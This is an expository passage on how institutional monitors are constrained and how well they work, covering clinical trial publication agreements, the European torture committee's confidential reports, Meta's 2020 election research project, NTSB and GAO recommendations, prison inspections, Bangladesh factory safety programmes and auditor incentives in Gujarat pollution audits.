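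In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of their 2006 letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the protocols of 44 industry-initiated randomised trials with the resulting papers. The ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Under 22 of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could look at the data as they accumulated, and in a further 16 it could stop the trial at any time, for any reason. None of the trial reports mentioned these facts.

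The researchers also read 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar results. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), a study of trial protocols and consent forms, gives the totals as 40 of 44 (91%) for the earlier trials and 41 of 44 (93%) for those from 2004.

Gøtzsche and colleagues did not count how often sponsors used these rights, and a sponsor that likes a manuscript has no reason to use them. Their sample consisted of published trials, so it could not include any whose results a sponsor had blocked completely. The study is therefore better evidence that readers were uninformed about these rights than that anyone softened a paper. Jonathan Gornall, writing in the *BMJ*, describes how a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and eventually made a formal accusation of scientific misconduct against them over the study, which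 he calls "apparently uncontroversial".

A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), covered 647 trial protocols that six ethics committees in three countries approved between 2000 and 2003. The committees gave the researchers access to their files, and the researchers did not ask the trials' sponsors for permission. Publication agreements were mentioned in 456 protocols, and 393 of those (86%) gave the industry partner a right to review or disapprove the manuscript. The paper's discussion gives the 86% as if it applied to all 647 protocols, but 393 of 647 is 61%.

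The 86% also combines the right to read a manuscript with the right to stop it, so it is not a rate of vetoes. The Danish figure of 22 in 44 is more useful for estimating that rate because it covers only approval and ownership, but it comes from far fewer trials in one country.

In the larger study, 197 of 268 published papers from trials with an accessible agreement (74%) did not report the agreement. The smaller study found the same pattern, more starkly. In 18 cases in the larger study, the authors' statements suggested that the industry partner had imposed no constraints, although the protocol contained some. About two thirds of the papers had at least one industry employee as a co-author. Through that employee, a sponsor can ask for changes without invoking any clause, so even honest disclosure of a review right would not have revealed this possible influence.

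### The torture committee's confidential reports

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has far better access than most monitors, but a government can keep the committee's findings secret. The committee works under a convention of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states. Its delegations can enter any place of detention, talk to detainees in private and read administrative and medical records, according to the Council of Europe's *35th General Report* (2026). The committee then sends the government a report, which stays confidential until the government agrees to its publication.

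This veto lets a government withhold a report but not change its wording. The government cannot, for example, remove a paragraph about beatings and publish the rest as the committee's view. Its objections go into a separate response. If a state refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the committee can issue a public statement without the state's consent, by a two-thirds vote of its members. That gives the committee some leverage, but such a statement is much less targeted than a routine report on a particular prison.

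Most governments do agree to publication. Adding up the country figures in the general report gives these totals at the end of 2025:

| | Reports sent | Published | Not published | Share published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 27 | 4 | 23 | 15% |
| Türkiye | 34 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 18 states with automatic publication | 169 | 165 | 4 | 98% |
| 27 other states | 316 | 304 | 12 | 96% |
| All | 546 | 500 | 46 | 92% |

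Some of the unpublished reports may be recent. The committee had published 518 reports by 4 November 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Preventing torture in Europe* (2026).

Russia accounts for half of all the unpublished reports. Delegations made 30 visits there between 1998 and 2021, and most of what they found remains secret. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, but Russia stayed in the convention. In October 2025 it gave notice that it would leave on 1 November 2026. The committee's president, Alan Mitchell, writes that no external independent body can now monitor Russian detention.

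A treaty thus protects a monitor less well than a statute but better than most contracts, since Russia had to give a year's notice. The veto is also easy to detect. The committee lists the places it visits and counts the reports it has sent, so anyone can work out which governments are withholding reports, whereas readers of the Danish trial papers had no comparable list.

Under the automatic publication procedure, a state gives up its veto in advance by authorising the committee to publish all future reports. San Marino became the eighteenth state to do this in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in January and February 2026. The procedure seems to have attracted governments that had little to hide or had already decided to publish. The first 18 states have published 98% of their reports, and three of the four missing ones concern Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria or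 a prison in Bender. But many of the 18 states' reports predate the procedure, and the 27 other states have published 96% of theirs without it. Russia and Türkiye, which have the most unpublished reports, never signed up.

Giving up the veto still binds later governments, which may be less willing to publish than the one that signed, but it does not make publication quick. The committee visited Albania, which has authorised automatic publication, from 26 January to 2 February 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the report on 17 September, seven and a half months after the visit ended. Albania had no veto, so writing the report and giving the government time to respond probably explain much of the wait.

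### Meta's 2020 election research

The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election were in nearly the opposite position to the torture committee. They could publish what they found, but Meta, which owns both platforms, decided what they could see.

Meta's researchers approached two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who recruited 15 more academics. Under the terms in the team's press release, carried by Scimex as *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* (2023), the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid the research costs, but the academics took no pay from the company. The academics received only aggregated data for analyses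 of all adult US users.

The project also had an independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose job was to judge whether the academics kept to their safeguards. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described observing 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all. He also did 41 interviews with Meta researchers and the academics' staff, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews.

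In "Independence by Permission", published in *Science* in 2023, Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes him as saying that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

Wagner's best evidence concerns access to data. The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the network data, and a Meta researcher replied that it could have been done. Another paper in the same project turned out to be using a different kind of network data. Wagner could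 not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. This account is second-hand, and Wagner found the same researchers forthcoming about methods. But the difficulty applies to any monitor that has to request data item by item, because it can only ask for what it knows or guesses to exist. Meta also ruled out experiments with new features designed by the academics, so they could test turning off the usual feed but not replacing it with a better one of their own.

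Wagner is more cautious about inferring motives. The first four papers included the experiments that changed people's feeds. Meta's researchers had recommended finishing these first, and had told him that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. Wagner accepts that this fits the cynical explanation that Meta wanted the first headlines to be mild. He accepts that it also fits a practical explanation, since experiments are easier to analyse than data that researchers must first merge with surveys, and leading journals like them.

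Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation (Clegg, 2023, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*). The academics claimed only that three months of changes to people's feeds had not noticeably altered their political attitudes. Wagner thought Clegg had gone beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. A monitored party with no power over a report can still give the public its own interpretation, and early access to the results gives it more time to prepare one.

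### The researchers' reply

The project's researchers reply that they had the final say over what they wrote, which Wagner does not dispute. Columbia Journalism Review reports that several of them, and Wagner, said Meta had provided nearly all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Tucker has said the project showed the value of platforms sharing data with outsiders, and Wagner agrees that many of the papers could not have existed without Meta's cooperation.

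Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), go further in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, a reply to different critics, Krause and colleagues. They strongly reject the claims that the project gave Meta control over how variables were coded and that it was part of a strategy to absolve the platforms. They also call it "problematic" that corporations have so much power over data access, which is close to Wagner's main complaint.

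The extent of Meta's control before the data reached the academics is still disputed. In *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, critics of the project object to industry control over data collection and curation. They also argue that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that reviewers cannot judge this reliance if the authors do not disclose it. Like the drug sponsors, Meta had employees among the co-authors. All three of its project leads are named on *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues.

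These critics also raise Meta's "break glass" measures, emergency changes to its news feed around the election. From about the start of November 2020, while the academics were comparing the normal feed with a chronological one, Meta temporarily changed the normal feed to promote more reliable news. University College Dublin (UCD) quotes Chhandak Bagchi, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on how his team noticed the overlap. The team argues that the experiment made the normal feed look better at filtering out untrustworthy news than it usually was.

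Meta replied that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. If that is right, the researchers were at fault for how they used the information, and better access would not have fixed the problem. Either way, it took outsiders with no stake in the partnership to raise it publicly.

The project also shows why late publication is weak evidence of pressure. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the team had planned to release results in summer 2021. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and Stroud's publication list at the University of Texas (2026) includes papers from the project that appeared in 2026. The lead researchers blamed the delay on the work of sorting and analysing the data, and Meta had no right to block findings. Even so, when the first results came out, Wagner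 doubted that they would lead to major changes on the platforms before the 2024 election. The partnership did not continue, and Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* notes that no such project covered that election.

### When confidentiality is justified

There are three serious arguments for confidentiality. Monitored parties may give a monitor more access, and speak more frankly, if they do not expect it to publish what it learns soon afterwards. Publishing a security weakness before it is fixed can help attackers, and publishing personal records can harm the people in them. Private review also lets a monitor correct mistakes that might otherwise ruin an innocent party's reputation or the monitor's own.

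The risk of error justifies a right to comment, but no further control over publication. The Meta project illustrates this fairly well. The company and the academics often argued about methods, and the academics sometimes took the company's advice, but the academics made the decisions. A drug sponsor could likewise correct a wrong dose in a manuscript without owning the data or having the power to approve the text.

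Privacy was a legitimate concern at Meta, whose records covered the political behaviour of millions of people. But academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them see raw data. The team in the 2020 project declined to do this because it wanted no financial tie to the company, so privacy was not the only barrier to seeing the records. Wagner also thought that Meta was nervous about close reading of users' posts for public relations reasons as well as privacy. An outsider cannot separate the two motives when the company alone applies the privacy test. Having someone else decide, such as a regulator or a data custodian that both sides accept, would protect users equally well and give the company less opportunity to put its own interests first.

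The torture committee provides the best case that confidentiality encourages candour. Russia probably would not have admitted foreign inspectors to its prisons 30 times if every report had been published immediately. Officials who read a confidential report may also have fixed problems that they would have denied in public, but outsiders cannot check this because the evidence is in the 23 unpublished reports. The high publication rate elsewhere suggests that most governments need confidentiality only temporarily, if at all, and 20 have now given up the right to insist on it. One compromise would be to release reports after a fixed number of years, or when a state leaves the convention. Some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms, but it is unclear how many.

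None of these arguments justifies hiding the review right itself. A trial report could have stated that the sponsor owned the data and had approved the manuscript without identifying patients or revealing trade secrets or frank conversations, but no report in the Danish sample stated this.

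## Duties to respond to a monitor's recommendations

A monitored party can ignore a published report. A mandate can make this harder by including a duty to respond, which requires someone to answer each recommendation but not to agree with it.

### The parts of a duty to respond

Suppose an inspector finds that the smoke alarms in an underground station do not work and recommends replacing them. The recommendation needs to name who should act on it. If the inspector addresses it to "the authorities", the station's operator and the transport ministry can each wait for the other to act. The recommendation also needs a deadline, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the recipient is slow to reply or refusing to.

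If an operator must give written reasons for refusing a recommendation, other people can check those reasons. For example, an operator that says new alarms cost too much has to defend that claim. Public tracking, usually in an online database, keeps the recommendation visible after press coverage ends. But the operator may report that it has replaced the alarms when it has only ordered them, so someone has to return to the site and test them.

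The last part is a sanction, which most systems leave to someone other than the monitor. A regulator might close the station, or a legislature might cut the operator's budget. Staff may speak more openly to an inspector who cannot fine their employer, and the inspector can recommend a precaution without the proof that a penalty would require. However, the regulator may be reluctant to close stations, or may have approved the faulty alarms itself.

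### A safety board that cannot give orders

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a statutory monitor that has most of these parts but cannot compel change. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an accident may expose failures by the department's own regulators.

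On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Federal law let staff of the National Transportation Safety Board inspect and test aircraft parts and examine records without Boeing's permission. The Board found that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

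The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* summarises the findings, which the Board published in June 2025. The Board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, as well as ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the department that regulates aircraft makers. Neither Boeing nor the FAA could veto the text, because the Board's own members adopt its major reports. The Board made 19 new recommendations and repeated five old ones.

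A recipient's duty to respond depends on who it is. Under section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and include a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board puts the recommendations and replies in a free public database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines.

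Boeing has no such duty, because section 1135 binds only the Secretary. The first tip in the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* is "Please respond," and the Board asks all recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, but companies are not required to do so.

Congress has occasionally set a consequence for failing to respond. A 2003 law required the department to report repeatedly on open recommendations about three subjects, including railway crossings and 15-passenger vans. If a report was more than 30 days late, the Board had to notify two congressional committees. The penalty was mild, but it made the delay known to people who control the department's budget and powers.

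The response to the January 2025 midair collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows how much the Board depends on these other institutions. In March 2025 the Board made two urgent recommendations about separating helicopters from airliners near the airport, and by its account the Secretary acted immediately. Its investigation ended in early 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later the Board complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the collision, though it credited Congress with some progress. One recommendation would require equipment that, in simulations, could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the crash. That summer the Board was still urging Congress to reconcile a Senate bill with a House bill, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

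### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The Board relies on the companies it investigates for much of its technical knowledge. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved in an accident to send specialists. After an air crash, it typically invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, while the FAA takes part by right. The specialists work under the Board's investigators and help to establish the facts, but do not write the analysis. Their organisations can submit their own proposed findings and probable cause.

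The argument for involving manufacturers in investigations is mainly practical. The people who designed a new aircraft know it best, and the Board could not afford to keep experts on every model. A manufacturer that hears about a defect during the investigation can also start fixing it before the final report.

A manufacturer may face ruinous lawsuits over the crash it is helping to explain. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review the Board commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that the parties' exposure to litigation creates conflicts of interest, and advised the Board to draw more on outside experts. The system is also lopsided, because Boeing's engineers can take part but the Board's rules exclude lawyers, insurers and people representing victims.

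The Alaska Airlines case suggests that the Board can stand up to a party. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after Boeing discussed non-public details with journalists, and a year later it found Boeing at fault. But the bolts in that case were missing, which left little room for argument. A manufacturer's influence is likely to matter more when the cause is ambiguous, for example when investigators have to decide whether a confusing instrument or an inattentive pilot caused an accident.

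### How the Board counts acceptance

The NTSB reports that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. It counts a recommendation as implemented if the recipient did what the NTSB asked, did more than it asked, or did something else that the NTSB considers adequate.

The 2025 figures can be broken down by recipient. Each recommendation is counted once for every recipient whose part in it the Board closed that year, regardless of when the Board issued it.

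| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Acceptable share of closed | Still open, unacceptable reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 18 | 0 | 100% | 126 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not given |
| All | 113 | 12 | 90% | |

The last column matters most. The Board had judged 197 replies from the department and the Coast Guard unacceptable but kept those recommendations open, presumably hoping to change the recipients' minds. If it had closed them all as failures at the end of 2025, the acceptable share for that year would have fallen from 90% to 35%, but the lifetime rate would have fallen only from 82% to about 81%.

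The lifetime rate is therefore a poor guide to the Board's current performance. An older, undated AVweb report, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, already put the rate at almost 82% when the Board had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The Board has since issued about 3,600 more.

Annual figures show changes sooner, but they depend on how recommendations are counted. For 2025, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures, while the annual report gives 113 and 12. The web page may count each recommendation only once, even if several organisations received it. The share of closures rated acceptable is similar, at 88% on the web page and 90% in the annual report.

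The Department of Transportation has a legal duty to reply to the Board, but it had a lower acceptance rate than other recipients. Of the recommendations to it that the Board closed in 2025, 82% ended acceptably (27 of 33), compared with 93% of those to all other recipients (86 of 92). The duty probably did not make the department less cooperative. The numbers are small, and the Board often asks regulators to write new rules, which can take years and attract opposition, whereas it may ask a company only to revise a manual. Still, the results show that a high acceptance rate is possible without a legal duty to reply and is not guaranteed by one.

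InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis with the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism, found that since 2000 nearly 25% of the Board's recommendations to the FAA had either been closed because the FAA's action was unacceptable or been replaced with new ones after a later crash. The second group shows that a crash can happen while a recommendation is still open, even if the regulator eventually acts.

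Acceptance rates also exclude changes made without a formal recommendation. The Board recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a fishing boat hit an uncharted rock and capsized near Karluk, Alaska, the Board contacted the agency that makes nautical charts, which added the rock. The Board may have had little influence on some of the 356, since its definition of a safety action includes those that begin independently of an investigation.

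### Government auditors and prison inspectors

US federal agencies must also respond to recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a statutory monitor that examines federal programmes for Congress. Federal law gives an agency head 180 days to tell GAO and the relevant congressional committees what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO then checks on each recommendation at least once a year. It writes separately to department heads about the recommendations it considers most important, and sent 31 such letters in fiscal year 2025.

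Agencies had implemented 77% of past recommendations in 2025, against a target of 80%, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The figure for 2024 was 70%, the lowest in five years. But between the two years, GAO began measuring implementation after five years instead of four, on the grounds that problems have become more complex and take longer to fix.

Both figures therefore appear to describe the same recommendations, those made in 2020, first after four years and then after five. On that reading, the 2025 figure reflects an extra year of work, in which agencies implemented almost a quarter of what was still outstanding, rather than greater responsiveness. The longer period is reasonable, but comparing 77% with the 75% to 77% for 2020 to 2023 means comparing five years of work with four.

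GAO also makes recommendations to Congress, which does not have to answer them. Congress has left nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 made since 2000 unresolved, according to FEDmanager's article *GAO*. It therefore seems to have dealt with roughly as large a share as the agencies have, though it has had much longer to do so, up to 26 years. Bills in the last two Congresses would have at least partly addressed 103 of the 277 recommendations still open in February 2026, GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* reports. Some of GAO's other figures also include partly addressed recommendations. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* counts 77% of its 2,148 recommendations on overlapping and duplicate programmes as addressed, but only 72% as fully addressed.

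An individual agency can also do very poorly even when the average is 77%. NASA had the same legal duty to respond as every other agency, but Legis1 reports that it made no progress in a year on four of GAO's priority recommendations, including ones on cybersecurity and the cost of the Artemis moon programme.

Prison inspectors in England and Wales can return to a prison to check whether it has acted on their recommendations, a power that GAO and the transport board mostly lack. They publish separate counts of the recommendations that prisons accepted and those that inspectors later found had been carried out. A return visit is a stricter test than reading a letter or a revised policy, because a prison can have an excellent plan for reducing violence and still be violent.

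Results on this test have been much worse. Peter Clarke, then Chief Inspector of Prisons, reported that in 2016–17 inspectors found more of their past recommendations not achieved than fully achieved. Comparing this directly with GAO's 77% would be unfair, because prisons usually had less than five years to act and inspectors counted partial success separately. The inspectorate has since replaced its long lists of recommendations with a limited number of "priority and key concerns" (HM Inspectorate of Prisons, *Reporting inspection findings*), so its older and newer figures are not comparable either.

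When inspectors returned to Swaleside prison in 2025, it had not fully addressed any of the concerns they had raised in 2023, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). The Chief Inspector then issued an Urgent Notification, which requires the Secretary of State to reply publicly with an action plan within 28 days. This is a strong duty to respond, yet Woodhill prison received its second Urgent Notification in March 2026, having deteriorated since its 2023 inspection despite substantial support.

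The inspectorate says it cannot enforce change. Fixing many of the problems it reports takes money, staff or building work that governors do not control. Lincoln prison had waited seven years for new boilers, and governors need permission from senior officials to spend more than £500 on a single item. A duty to respond does little good if the person responding cannot pay for the repair. The inspectorate also finds improvement on return visits, for example at the Harmondsworth immigration removal centre, which it now considers well led.

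These differences suggest that a statutory mandate gives monitors access and a response more reliably than it brings about change. All three bodies look far more successful than the forest monitors in the Congo Basin, whose reports recorded action on only 8% of recommendations. But those reports covered only a few months, and the forest ministries had less money and much less reason to fear their legislatures.

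### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

Companies can attach a sanction to a finding without a statute. After the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, foreign clothing companies set up two inspection programmes for the Bangladeshi factories that supplied them. More than 200 companies, most of them European, joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, an agreement with trade unions that covered about 1,600 factories. Gap, Walmart and other North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered roughly 700. Several hundred factories belonged to both.

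The Accord included nearly every part of a duty to respond. Engineers working under an independent chief inspector examined each factory and published their reports. The factory then had to agree to a repair plan with deadlines. Engineers returned to check the repairs, and the Accord published the factory's progress. If the owner refused to make repairs, the companies had to stop buying from the factory, which could put it out of business. The companies also had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs.

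The buyers also had duties, which the unions could enforce through binding arbitration. In 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two companies for failing to make their suppliers complete repairs on time. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million in January 2018.

The Alliance also inspected factories, published repair plans and cut off suppliers that fell too far behind. The main difference was who could hold the buyers to their promises. Companies dominated the Alliance's board, and unions could not take a member to arbitration.

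On the headline figures, the company-led Alliance did at least as well as the Accord. The Accord reported that its factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections by spring 2018, when the first agreement expired, and about 90% by the end of that year. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed in December 2018.

A small gap like this could easily come from which factories are counted. Both programmes expelled factories that did not make repairs, and the repair rate for the remaining factories rises whenever one with a below-average rate leaves. Suppose a programme covers 100 factories with ten hazards each, and 80 factories fix 95% of their hazards while 20 fix only 30%. The overall rate is 82%. If the programme expels those 20 factories, it can report 95% without any further repairs, and the workers in the expelled factories may be no safer than before. Rates that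 count every hazard equally also give a missing exit sign the same weight as a weak column.

Public reports let outsiders check some of this. *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), by four labour rights groups, compared the Alliance's ratings of factories in both programmes with the Accord's inspection records. It concluded that the Alliance was calling factories "on track" even though they had missed deadlines for important repairs. The groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not neutral, but anyone could look up the records they used.

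There is less causal evidence. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports a randomised trial in 84 of the Alliance's factories. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance began enforcing this rule in a randomly chosen group of factories before the others. Enforcement increased compliance and slightly improved measured safety, with no detectable harm to wages or employment. This is good evidence that pressure from buyers can make a law work better, but the trial tested one requirement rather than the whole programme.

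*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) uses national survey data to compare garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, and finds that working conditions in the garment industry improved substantially. The estimate combines the effects of both programmes, a higher minimum wage and other changes of the period, so neither study can show whether the Accord did better than the Alliance.

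The Alliance's results are evidence against the idea that factories repair their buildings only if unions can take buyers to arbitration. But the Alliance worked alongside the Accord, in some of the same factories and to similar technical standards, and might have achieved less alone. Both programmes also had the same strongest sanction, which was that a factory owner who ignored either of them could lose most of his customers. Prison inspectors lack this sanction, because a prison that ignores them will still receive prisoners.

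### Easy recommendations and changes already planned

A monitor can get a high acceptance rate by asking for less. It can recommend that an agency "review" its procedures rather than change them, or drop a proposal it expects the minister to reject. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff learn which recommendations get results, and practical ones are often better than grand ones.

Both American bodies have an incentive to make recommendations that are easy to accept. GAO sets itself an annual target of 80%, and the transport board celebrates "Recommendations That Got Results" each month in the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. Neither seems to ask only for easy things, since GAO missed its target and the board lists 197 replies as unacceptable. Still, readers can't tell from the rate alone whether a monitor is persuasive or timid.

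Recommendations vary so much in value that the implementation rate may not matter greatly. GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in 2025, of which $16.6 billion (26%) came from better fraud controls in one pandemic loan programme. An office that achieved this but failed to secure a hundred minor administrative changes would still have served taxpayers well, despite its very low implementation rate. GAO has also said that raising the share implemented by ten percentage points could be worth billions of dollars in a typical year. That may be true, but the recommendations agencies haven't implemented could be worth much more or much less than those they have.

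The monitored party can also raise the acceptance rate by accepting recommendations to do what it already planned. Suppose two monitors each make ten recommendations to different agencies. The first agency had already planned six of the recommended changes and accepts those and two more, for a rate of 80%. The second agency had planned none and accepts four, for a rate of 40%. If both agencies make the changes they accepted, the second monitor has caused four changes and the first has caused two, even though the second's acceptance rate is half as high.

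Such overlap is probably common, because monitors talk to staff who know what is wrong and may have been trying to fix it for years. An official may ask a monitor to recommend a change so that she can use the report to win an argument with the finance department. In that case, she already wanted the change, but it might never have happened without the report.

GAO has a partial safeguard. Before it claims a benefit, its staff must document that its work caused the change and show that the agency has substantially completed the action. For financial benefits, GAO generally uses someone else's estimate of the savings. But its own staff document the causal link, and the rule applies to the benefits GAO claims rather than to every recommendation in the 77%.

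Randomisation like Boudreau's would give a better answer. A prison inspectorate, for example, could choose at random which of several similar prisons to visit first, then compare safety in those prisons with safety in the others before inspectors reach the rest. An easier method would be to ask an agency to list the changes it already plans before it sees the draft report. The agency might pad the list to look forward-thinking, so the monitor would also need to ask for budgets or documents dated before the investigation began.

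## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the monitor

A monitor that controls the content of its reports may still leave out a finding to keep its contract. This can happen even if the monitored party has no right to review the reports and never asks for the omission, because the monitor knows that the monitored party chose it, pays it and will decide whether to hire it again.

Dismissal is the most visible of these powers, and the Cambodian government used it when it suspended Global Witness' project in 2003. Letting a contract lapse attracts less attention, since the client need not give a reason and can say that another monitor was cheaper. The prospect of losing the contract may influence monitors even if the client never lets it lapse.

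### When it pays to report

Suppose a paper mill hires an auditor, who finds that the mill discharges more waste than its permit allows. An auditor who cares only about money will report the finding when

qV < pR

The auditor compares the expected cost of reporting a finding with the expected cost of leaving it out. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the contract by q, and the contract is worth V to the auditor. If the auditor leaves it out, p is the chance that someone discovers the omission, and R is what discovery would cost the auditor, for example in fines and lost certification.

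The figures in this example are invented. The contract is worth $30,000 to the auditor over the next few years, and reporting the discharge raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. An auditor who hides the discharge has a 2% chance of being found out, which would cost it $200,000. On average, reporting costs the auditor $15,000 and silence costs $4,000, so it does not report the discharge.

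A regulator could change this by ordering back-checks, surprise visits in which someone else repeats the auditor's measurements. The regulator could also assign the auditor, so that the mill cannot replace one it dislikes.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Auditor's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mill chooses the auditor | $15,000 | $4,000 | Silence |
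| Mill chooses, and back-checks raise p to 20% | $15,000 | $40,000 | Report |
| Regulator assigns the auditor, so q is 0 | $0 | $4,000 | Report |
| Regulator assigns, but mill offers a $10,000 bribe | $10,000 | $4,000 | Silence |
| Regulator assigns and back-checks, same bribe | $10,000 | $40,000 | Report |

Assigning the auditor and back-checking the audits each work alone unless the mill offers a bribe, which the auditor would lose by reporting the pollution. An assigned auditor will stay silent for any bribe above $4,000 if there are no back-checks. Back-checks raise that threshold to $40,000, and the mill may then find it cheaper to treat its waste.

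Paying auditors more does not necessarily help. If an auditor has ten equally valuable clients and would lose all of them on discovery, R is ten times V, and the condition reduces to q < 10p. The fee no longer affects the condition, because raising it increases the loss from discovery and the loss from being dismissed by the same proportion. A higher fee helps more when the regulator assigns the auditor, because the client cannot threaten to withdraw it.

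The condition leaves out honesty and professional pride, which lead some auditors to report even when doing so loses them money. It also assumes that the auditor has measured the discharge. An auditor who doesn't measure it saves the laboratory costs and has no results to withhold.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of business a monitor has at stake affects its findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

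### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and her three co-authors tested a change in these incentives in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a High Court scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to send a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollution.

The scheme's written rules were strict. The Board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

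The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
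- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

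Under the old system, much of the reporting was false. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading there complies with the limit without looking suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors' figure was about 29 percentage points higher.

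The new system cut this gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported readings just under the particle limit at 39% of plants, while the back-checks found such readings at 14%.

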